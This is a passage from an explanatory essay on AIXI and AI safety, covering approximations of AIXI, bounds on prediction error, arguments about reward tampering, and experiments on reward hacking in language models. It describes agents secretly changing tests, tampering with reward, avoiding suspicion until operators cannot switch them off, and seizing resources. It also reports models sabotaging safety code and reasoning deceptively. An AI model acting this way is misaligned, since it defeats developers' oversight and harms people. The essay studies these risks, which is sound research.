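She also shows that even a simple environment without traps can take a very long time to learn. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a 30-bit password, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. Describing this environment takes about 30 bits more than describing the terminal, and the correct sequence has only 30 actions. But if all passwords are equally likely, no agent can do better than trying each one in turn, which takes about 537 million attempts on average. For a pure predictor, those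 30 bits would add only about 10 to the bound on total squared error. Researchers therefore can't simply apply the learning rates of Solomonoff induction to agents.

An efficient agent also can't include a full simulation of the real world among its hypotheses, so all of them will be wrong to some extent. Kosoy's main response is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. To deal with traps, she suggests that an agent could begin with actions that people know to be safe and use what it learns to discover others. In 2023 she was optimistic about the approach but wrote that most of the work still lay ahead.

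### A direct theory of deep learning

Researchers might instead develop a theory of deep learning without starting from AIXI. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn from something like a frugal universal prior. If so, studying them could reveal what that prior is. She gives this route lower priority because many academics already work on it, and because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

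AIXI Labs replies that even with a perfect account of how networks generalise, developers would still have to choose the right generalisation. An engineer might be able to predict that a network will learn one of two goals, but not know which is safe in an unforeseen situation. This is a fair point, but AIXI's definition doesn't identify the right goal either. A direct theory would also have an advantage, because it would apply to the systems that companies deploy without a separate argument connecting them to an ideal. The two approaches could support each other, and Ebtekar and colleagues want to use Solomonoff induction as a baseline for measuring how real networks differ from it.

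### Is AIXI meant to replace deep learning?

AIXI's main advocates in AI safety do not propose it as a replacement for deep learning. AIXI Labs wants to analyse the safety of AIXI variants and then adapt the most promising methods to agents based on language models. In replies to comments on its announcement, it says that it does not plan to build approximations to AIXI or encourage developers to use RL to make language models more like AIXI, and that if anything it will argue against using RL this way. In one reply, it describes language models as the best known approximation to AIXI and says it is trying to understand these models.

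Others do want to build something closer to the ideal. According to AIXI Labs, a startup called Q Labs wants to create AIXI itself.

Few agent-foundations researchers work on AIXI, although there seems to be no reliable count. Wyeth reports that people in the field often use AIXI as a negative example. He names Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, as an exception. A sympathetic commenter on Wyeth's post says the people doing such work are "a tiny minority" even among the more mathematical alignment researchers. In its launch announcement, AIXI Labs listed two research fellows of its own and two from another programme. Wyeth is moving towards more direct safety work, partly because his earlier views about the limits of language models led to poor predictions, and he now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon.

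## How closely can a real system approximate AIXI?

Programs built directly from AIXI's formula have learned small games but have not scaled to harder problems. Large neural networks come closer to AIXI's ability to predict many kinds of data, though nobody knows how close. A predictor with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in the situations that an agent's own actions create.

### AIXItl

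Hutter's 2000 paper included a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl. It considers only programs shorter than *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl uses only programs with a proof that their estimates are never too high, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

There are about $2^l$ programs shorter than *l* bits, so each decision takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps, in addition to an initial search for proofs. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about enough to store a 12-letter word. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each program for one step. AIXItl shows that a computable version of AIXI exists, but it is too slow to be practical.

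### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces each half of AIXI's formula with a substitute that requires less computation.

For prediction, it replaces the list of all programs with prediction suffix trees. The most recent bits of the history determine a path through a tree to a leaf, which gives a probability for the next bit. The number of possible trees grows very fast with depth, from 26 of depth 3 or less to 458,330 of depth 5 or less. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm can still compute the exact Bayesian mixture of all of them, because the trees share most of their parts. Like AIXI, CTW gives simpler hypotheses more weight.

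MC-AIXI-CTW plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of expectimax. It samples possible futures from its predictions, records the average reward after each action, and takes more samples of actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. In tic-tac-toe, the agent has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so a full nine-step search would cover about $10^{47}$ sequences. The agent played almost optimally with 2,500 samples per move, which took about four seconds.

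The agent had to learn the rules of every game from experience. In one game, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, the other door has about a 97% chance of being safe, and opening it yields about +6.7 points on average. The agent came close to optimal play after 25,000 steps.

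Across eight small games, MC-AIXI-CTW did as well as or better than two other general-purpose learning algorithms. It needed 5 million steps to play a three-card version of poker well. Most of the games barely tested its planning, however. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that compared only first actions and simulated random moves after them, the results hardly changed in most games. The clear exception was a harder tiger game, where the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. Its average reward there fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

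The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

### Why it did not scale

Suffix trees can't represent most of the real world. In Pac-Man, the agent predicted from the last 96 bits of its history, which covered fewer than four steps at 26 bits each. A single greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels has 32,768 bits at the usual 8 bits per pixel. CTW also generalises only between histories that share their most recent bits, whereas a neural network can learn that two images show the same object even if most of their pixels differ. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

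The agent also lacked the computing power to explore the way AIXI does. AIXI tries an uncertain action when the information might lead to more reward at any later time, but in Pac-Man the agent looked only four steps ahead. Its designers therefore made it move at random, almost all the time at first and less often later.

MC-AIXI-CTW gives up much of AIXI's generality too. The best guarantee for its long-run reward covers only environments that have no traps and whose rules never change, and Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for it isn't completely rigorous. An agent-foundations researcher who turned to AIXI because standard RL theory leaves out traps would find that this guarantee leaves them out as well.

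### Predicting its own behaviour

Later researchers tried to replace AIXI's planning with learning. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching for the best ones. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a second mixture, of policies that it might be following. At each step, it estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It then uses that choice as new evidence about its own policy.

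In the original two-program example, Self-AIXI's first action depends on how it predicts its own second action. With two steps left, AIXI takes R first to find out whether it pays, which is worthwhile only because it expects to use the result. Its expected total is 0.64. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will choose its second action at random, it values starting with R at 0.45 and starting with L at 0.55, so it takes L.

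Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's over time. Kim and Lee write that this proof relied on strong ad hoc assumptions. They use a different technique to show that the agent becomes nearly optimal without those assumptions. Self-AIXI resembles RL systems that learn from their own improved decisions, but it requires exact Bayesian prediction over a universal class, so no computer can run it.

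### Predicting returns without a world model

In February 2026, Kim and Lee introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the first model-free agent proven near-optimal in such general environments. AIQI predicts its own return for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

It predicts the discounted reward over the next *H* steps,

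$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

rounded down to one of a finite number of levels, where γ is the discount factor.

The agent can't check a prediction until all *H* rewards have arrived. If *H* is 10, the return from step 100 includes the reward at step 109. AIQI therefore rotates through at least *H* separate predictors. With ten predictors, one would handle steps 100, 110 and 120, and another would handle steps 101, 111 and 121. Each predictor's last return is then complete before that predictor is used again.

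Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above 0, AIQI can be configured to be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This property is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality because it allows a long-run gap of up to ε from optimal value. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, has this property when ε is below ¼. AIQI can have it because it keeps exploring at random.

The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own returns. This condition is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee can satisfy it by giving the agent a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, but no real computer has one.

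AIQI's random exploration is also dangerous, because AIQI will eventually take an action that leads to a trap if that action stays available. As with Thompson sampling, the agent still counts as near-optimal under the theorem after it falls into the trap. The result shows that near-optimal behaviour in the long run doesn't require planning with a world model, but it doesn't make AIQI a good basis for a safe agent.

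### Training networks on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the output of many randomly chosen programs. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, *Entropy*, 2026) reviews this work, much of it by the same researchers.

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias. Its parameters can't store the bias of the next coin, so it has to estimate that bias from the earlier tosses in the current sequence. If all biases are equally common in training, the best prediction after 7 heads in 10 tosses is a 2/3 chance of heads, which is also what an exact Bayesian predictor gives. More generally, when sequences come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, with their training frequencies as the prior.

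If the sequences come from random programs on a universal machine, that mixture is the Solomonoff prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues made this practical in 2024 by limiting program length and the number of steps each program ran. They proved that the resulting distribution approaches the Solomonoff prior as the limits grow. Most random programs produce dull output, so they also used a sampling method that raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that such changes to the sampling can keep the prior universal.

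Small experiments support the idea. Networks trained on coin tosses matched exact Bayesian predictions, and networks trained on data from random suffix trees matched the predictions of CTW, the predictor inside MC-AIXI-CTW. Training on random programs also improved prediction on other tasks, such as reversing a string.

A network that matches a Bayesian predictor in training may not match it under other conditions. Researchers trained networks on suffix-tree sequences of 256 steps and tested them on sequences of 1,024. An older type of recurrent network got gradually worse, while transformers failed badly. CTW works at any length, so matching a Bayesian predictor in training doesn't show that a network has learned the same general method.

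### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues think large language models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They argue that many different processes produce human text, so a model that predicts it well must learn to infer many kinds of process from context. The theorem behind this argument applies to a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, whereas real models have limited size, data and training. Their training text also doesn't include the output of every computable program, so even a perfect predictor of that text would be a Bayesian mixture with a prior different from Solomonoff's.

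The best direct evidence comes from data compression, because a good predictor can encode likely data in fewer bits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed image data to 48% of its original size without any training on images, compared with 61.7% for the standard image format PNG. It also beat a specialised audio format. This shows that the model can find patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data, which would be hard to explain if it were just a store of memorised text.

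But the comparison leaves out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test used 1 gigabyte of data. Solomonoff induction gives long programs very little weight, so a fair comparison with it would have to count the model's size or treat the model as information the learner already had. Much smaller networks can beat standard compressors even when their size is counted, but only on the kinds of data they trained on.

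There is also evidence that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors. When the order of the data doesn't matter, adding data sampled from a Bayesian predictor's own predictions should not change its prediction on average. In the coin example, a sampled head would raise the predicted chance of heads from 2/3 to 9/13 and a sampled tail would lower it to 8/13, but the weighted average is still 2/3. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models systematically broke this rule. They reply, correctly, that the theory requires exact Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, but this means the theory can't establish how close any actual model is to that behaviour.

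Language models therefore share some abilities with Solomonoff induction, such as learning quickly from context and compressing unfamiliar data. The stronger claim that their predictions are numerically close to Solomonoff's across computable environments has not been established. Researchers can't test it directly because they can't compute Solomonoff's predictions.

### From predicting to acting

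A predictor may also go wrong when it starts to choose actions. Suppose an expert can see which of two doors is safe and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that opened doors are safe. If it then opens a door at random, it may conclude from its own choice that the door is safe. Researchers call this a causal delusion. AIXI avoids it because its formula treats actions as inputs to the candidate programs and never as evidence about which program is true.

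Training by interaction can correct such mistakes, because the agent sees what its own actions cause. Adaptive Agent, a DeepMind system trained with RL on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, could adapt to a new task within a handful of attempts. By contrast, when one study tested how well language models learn from expert examples, frontier models at the time could explain perfect tic-tac-toe strategy but often failed to play it. Newer agents complete much longer tasks, so this failure may not be permanent.

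Another approach would combine a language model's predictions with AIXI's planning. A commenter on AIXI Labs' launch announcement suggests rebuilding MC-AIXI with a language model that proposes actions and writes programs to define rewards. The organisation replies that it has had much the same idea, which it calls MC-AIXI-LLM. Such an agent's performance would depend on how its prediction errors affected its decisions.

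### How prediction errors grow

In October 2026, Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proved limits on this effect. He considers an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, using a predictor that has learned to imitate a Bayesian mixture. The predictor trains on episodes from many environments, or tasks, each of which appears as often as its prior weight implies. Three quantities determine the bound:

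- **Training error, η.** The extra loss of the predictor over a whole training episode, compared with the exact mixture. It is an average over episodes, in bits.
- **Task weight, *w*.** The prior weight of the environment that the agent actually faces.
- **Coverage ratio, κ.** A situation here is a complete history together with the next action. For each situation, divide the probability that the agent's current policy reaches it by the probability that the training policy did. The coverage ratio is the largest result.

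If the two policies are the same, κ is 1. If the current policy reaches some situation ten times as often as the training policy, and no other situation has a larger ratio, κ is 10. If the current policy can reach a situation that the training policy never could, κ is infinite.

The expected total squared error of the agent's predictions is then at most

$$2\ln 2\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}\right)$$

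The first term would remain even with the exact mixture, and the second comes from the approximation. The squared error is at most 2 at each step, so the total is at most twice the number of steps, and the bound is useful only if it is lower than that. The table gives the bound for a task with a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

| Training error (bits) | Coverage ratio | Bound on total squared error | Useful only above |
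|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 14,564 | 7,282 steps |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,481 | 740 steps |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 42 | 21 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 29 | 14 steps |

A tighter version of the bound lowers the first figure to about 7,917 and the last to about 21, but the overall conclusion is the same.

The bound in the first row is so high because rare mistakes hardly affect the average error. This task makes up about one in a million training episodes, and the training policy may reach the relevant situation only a tenth as often as the agent will. In that case, an error of 10,000 bits there would add only about 0.001 bits to the average. Increasing an environment's description length from 20 to 40 bits doubles the error bound for exact Solomonoff induction, but it can make the second term a million times larger for an approximate predictor.

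The penalties for a rare task and for poor coverage multiply when the agent reaches a poorly covered situation after its observations have revealed which task it faces. If nothing it has seen so far distinguishes the task from the others, the task's weight doesn't increase the error from approximation.

Suwandi also proves that, in the worst case, the penalty is unavoidable up to a constant factor. Infinitely many computable environments allow an error of this size, even when the predictor is computable. But he constructs the predictors for the proof, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such bad ones. A developer also can't look up η for a real model. Measuring it for a universal mixture would require the mixture's own predictions, and a low test loss doesn't establish it.

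### Why planning finds the errors

Planning makes rare errors more likely to matter, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction may be highest because it is wrong. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses between two actions *L* times and receives a reward only at the end. Every sequence of actions gives an expected reward of 0.5, except the one that uses the first action every time, which gives 0.25. The predictor expects 0.75 from that sequence and is right about all the others.

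If *L* is 20 and the training policy acts at random, it tries the bad sequence about once in a million episodes. The training error is less than a millionth of a bit. But the planner compares all the sequences and picks the bad one every time, so it gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. This happens even though the bad sequence has a simple description, "always take the first action".

If a planner wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the error can last longer than if it wrongly predicts success, even if the agent keeps learning, because the agent never tries the action. AIXI never tries R in the trap example for the same reason.

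Suwandi gives a more useful bound for planning, which doesn't require every situation to have good coverage. Call a situation poorly covered if the policy reaches it more than *c* times as often as the training policy did, and let δ be the probability of entering any such situation. For rewards that total between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

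With a training error of 0.001 bits, *c* = 10 and δ = 2%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.08. A developer could make δ smaller by collecting training data from policies like the one the agent will use, or by keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour. The bound concerns the agent's value under the Bayesian mixture, so it provides no protection if the ideal agent would itself do badly in the real environment. Suwandi also applies his results to agents that hand control to a mentor.

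### Do powerful agents converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs relies on its broader, unproved claim that long-horizon RL agents that keep learning converge towards "some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It leaves some questions open, including how limits on computing power affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses and how an improving agent should reason about itself.

The theorems on Self-AIXI and AIQI show that agents can use learning to do much of what AIXI does by planning. That makes the claim more plausible, but both agents need an ideal predictor from the start. Neither theorem shows that a trained network acquires such a predictor as it gets larger.

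The phrase "some version of AIXI" is also very broad. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy that earns some reward. Unless the prior is restricted, very different agents could all count as versions of AIXI, and the claim would predict little about their behaviour. A testable claim would have to specify the prior, perhaps the one a network acquires from pretraining, and predict what agents with that prior will do.

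The commenter who argues that AIXI solves the wrong problem makes a different objection, about the agent's goal. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The developer wants a working program, and the reward is a signal of that. If AIXI were the agent and could secretly change the tests, it would value the resulting rewards as much as any others. An agent designed to assist the developer would treat a passed test as evidence of what the developer wants, and would get no such evidence from a test it had changed itself. This difference hardly matters in a simple computer game, where the developer wants a high score and the agent is too weak to cheat.

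The commenter thinks current training methods have lasted because they let developers convey what people want reasonably well. Developers pretrain a model and then apply RL in short, separate episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. People can judge a short episode more easily than a long one, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a model will generalise. On this view, developers will move to longer horizons only if they can still convey what they want, so market pressure would push them away from building agents like AIXI.

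This is a good objection to treating today's systems as early versions of AIXI. Most of them stop updating their parameters after training, and their RL episodes end, so they aren't the continually learning agents that AIXI Labs has in mind. The objection is weaker as a forecast. The update rule doesn't include the developer's intention, and GRPO makes any rewarded answer more likely, including one that passed because the agent changed the test. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to train agents on longer tasks, where such cheating is harder for people to notice.

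The commenter would be more convinced by a series of agents, each better at assisting people than the last, that ends with an agent that ignores people's wishes as AIXI would. AIXI Labs does not offer such a series in its replies. The evidence that learned predictors can approach parts of AIXI is therefore stronger than the evidence that capable agents will adopt AIXI's goal.

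## Does an agent trained on reward come to pursue reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but what a trained network pursues is much less clear. The network might come to pursue the reward itself, the task its developers intended, or something that only accompanied reward during training. Theorems about AIXI apply most directly to networks that pursue reward.

### Why an advanced agent might tamper with its reward

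Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task the developers wanted to reward. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably tamper, with catastrophic results. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

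He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is compared with how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that developers might reward the wrong thing. But the agent runs on a computer, so a camera has to film the box and a program has to turn the picture into a reward.

Two explanations now fit everything the agent has seen. The reward equals the number on the box in the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't show which model is right. The agent could find out by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for human smiles glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera.

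The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information that it can use later.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
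6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test. The result refutes the distal model, because the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward, whatever the box displays. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible.

A small amount of cheating wouldn't achieve this, since people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore expects the agent to avoid anything suspicious until it can prevent interference, which assumptions 5 and 6 allow. Even then it would keep gathering resources, because more energy would always make its camera slightly safer, for example by helping protect it from a comet. People need some of that energy to grow food.

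### When the test is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how much depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step under both models. Covering the camera with a picture of the number 1 earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true and nothing if the distal model is true. The agent gives the proximal model a probability of *p*, and it has *n* steps left. Testing once and then doing whatever works better beats ordinary work if

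$$n>\frac{1.5\,(1-p)}{p}$$

If *p* is 1%, the test is worth trying with 149 or more steps left, but if *p* is one in a billion, about 1.5 billion steps must remain.

These figures assume that nobody reacts to the test. If the operators might notice it and switch the agent off for good, the test could be a trap. With *p* at 1%, a chance of shutdown above about 0.7% makes the test a bad choice however long the horizon is. Assumption 4 therefore requires a test that almost nobody would detect or mind. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that gives up little reward. This seems plausible for an agent far more capable than its operators, but nobody has proved it.

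### Which assumptions can fail

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the agent's task. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler model than one in which the program runs on a computer on planet Earth and someone could alter that computer. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

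Developers could try to make the proximal model more complicated. One interviewer suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could change its model to "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the cancel button", which still fits the data. He would like researchers to investigate whether many such complications together could rule out the proximal model.

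Designers can make other assumptions fail. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little time to benefit from a test, so assumption 4 fails. Secure confinement could make assumption 5 fail, and Cohen has designed an agent for which assumption 2 fails. Theorists have also proposed changing the objective so that an agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting that function, though it might still feed the function false inputs.

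Some critics reject the step from assumption 1 to the agent's behaviour. One of them compares the agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation but doesn't take it, because it would change what he cares about. An agent might likewise understand where its reward comes from and not want it. Cohen answers that the argument applies to any agent that chooses its actions to get as much reward as possible, whatever its deeper motives. That is right, but trained agents may not choose their actions this way.

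### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep RL won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward without eating a pizza than eat the pizza without receiving the reward.

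His reasoning follows from how the updates work. In GRPO, for example, the reward only determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an answer after the network has produced it. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it. If a robot heads towards pizza and gets a reward, the update strengthens whatever calculations led it there, which might concern the smell of the pizza, the look of it or the command the robot received. An agent that never tampers with its reward never gets rewarded for tampering, so training has no tampering to reinforce.

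In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. The argument still applies to GRPO, a common way of training language models, but not to AIXI, which is model-based. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

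But Turner has since acknowledged that language models also expose a mistake in the original argument. He had reasoned that a network would acquire its main goals early in RL, before it had learned anything about reward. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins. If the model sometimes reasons about how to get a high reward and this helps, RL can reinforce the habit. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

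Cohen's reply to Turner concerns agents that have to learn while they act. An agent playing a long series of unfamiliar games, for example, has to work out what counts as success in each one, mainly from the score on the screen. To do well, it must treat some observation as information about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

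Turner and Cohen disagree partly about words. Turner might say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that the program is convinced that reward comes from winning, but they would predict the same behaviour. Their substantive disagreement is over how reliably training makes a capable agent pursue the intended task. Cohen thinks this reliability requires an enormous bias, which developers shouldn't assume they have created.

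Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't aim for that, and many use contraception. Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser. It can select only on things that have happened, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough to affect human instincts. An RL algorithm with a world model could instead train a policy on imagined situations before they occur. This distinction is fair, but it applies better to model-based training than to GRPO, which learns only from answers the model has produced.

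### Will continual training select for reward-seeking?

In a reply to a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that today's trained systems don't receive rewards while people use them, but he expects this to change. AI companies want agents that work on tasks for weeks and learn as they go. Such an agent would probably receive many reward-based updates during a single task and could infer from them how well it was doing. Developers might even show it the rewards directly to help steer it. He argues that the agent's training target would then closely resemble AIXI's.

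In his view, training on a very wide range of tasks then selects for pursuing reward, because an agent with any other goal will sometimes get less reward than it could. If a goal leads to the highest-reward behaviour in 99% of episodes, an agent with that goal would miss out on reward in about 10,000 of a million episodes, and the updates from those episodes would train the agent away from that goal.

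Wyeth describes three ways in which a system could nevertheless stop pursuing reward, or never have pursued it:

- **A change from training to deployment.** Rewards might no longer lead to updates in the same way, so whatever the system learned to optimise in training no longer makes sense.
- **A change of mind.** A superintelligent system might reflect on its situation and stop caring about reward, perhaps after realising that rewards are just another part of the physical world. It could keep collecting them to avoid further updates, and then act on its new goal at the first good opportunity.
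- **A substitute goal.** The system might have cared all along about something that matched reward very closely. It could behave well through several deployments until a new year, a new president or a very strange prompt separated the two.

Conversations with Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the second and especially the third. He reasons that neural networks are dangerous only because they generalise well. A goal that changes on a certain date resembles "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which roughly means green before some date and blue after it. Wyeth asks why, if a new year could switch a network's goal, it wouldn't break the network's abilities too.

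The comparison between goals and abilities isn't exact, however. A false belief about how a programming language works makes an agent fail at coding whatever its goal is, so training tends to correct it. "Finish the task" and "get the reward" lead to the same actions until the agent can get one without the other. If that never happens in training, the updates have no error to correct. A preference for simple goals doesn't necessarily favour reward-seeking either, because for a network that has learned from human writing, "do what the user asked" may be at least as simple as "maximise the reward".

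Wyeth doesn't claim to have settled whether an agent trained on reward comes to pursue it. He isn't convinced there is a problem, but he says this doesn't mean developers should proceed as if there were none. He considers both outcomes dangerous by default, since a system that does pursue reward has a reason to tamper with it.

### What experiments have found

The best-known early experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure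 much less common.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in the original training levels, so the rewards couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. The experiment supports Turner's claim that a reward function doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. But the agent was a small network trained on only one game, whereas Wyeth's argument concerns systems that have trained on many tasks and keep learning. The improvement from adding a few varied levels fits his view that varied training removes substitute goals.

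*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study, directly tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering the user to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, a situation it had never trained on. The model changed its own reward in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. A model that had not trained on the series of tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

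Turner counts the low rate as evidence for his view, because the model almost never took an easy opportunity to raise its reward. The study also gives some support to the other side, since learning to cheat in minor ways made the model slightly more likely to tamper with its reward, although nobody had trained it to tamper.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, provides the clearest evidence on how cheating spreads. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described such tricks. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked.

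As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about its alignment in about half of its answers. When they asked it to work on the code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

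Changing the instructions largely prevented this spread. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in nearly every task, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from them depended on how it understood its own behaviour. This fits Turner's account better than the idea that RL simply installs a desire for reward. Such a desire alone also wouldn't explain why the model sabotaged a safety project, since that earned it no reward. However, the researchers had deliberately made ways to cheat easy for the model to find, so the figures don't show how often normal training leads to such misbehaviour.

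A model's written reasoning is often incomplete, so reading it may not reveal whether the model wants reward. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers trained models in six artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

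Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may not value reward for its own sake. Turner notes that the model might be using the word loosely to mean "do well", copying how people write about AI, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because a model might extract an answer to earn reward or to appear to have finished the task.

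Researchers can create a reward-seeking model on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing 52 invented biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it then exploited the rest too. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores, not just how to exploit the biases it was trained on. Producing this aim took special training that paired documents about the biases with rewards for exploiting them.

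Turner has set a demanding standard for evidence against his prediction. After ordinary RL, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, and also try to influence the signal itself. None of these experiments meets that standard. They do show that the same rewards can produce different goals, so it is risky to treat any particular network as a version of AIXI without testing it.

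### Malign hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior

AIXI's goal can't drift, but its beliefs about what brings reward can be badly wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior may even contain hypotheses that deliberately mislead whoever uses it. His argument is speculative and goes roughly as follows:

1. Simple physical laws can generate complicated worlds, so some short programs in the prior simulate entire universes.
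2. Some of those universes may contain intelligent beings, who could work out that agents elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions.
3. These beings could predict such an agent's observations and display the predictions somewhere easy to locate in their own universe. A program that simulates their universe and prints out the display is then one of the agent's hypotheses, with an excellent record.
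4. At an important moment, the beings could display a false prediction that made the agent do what they wanted.

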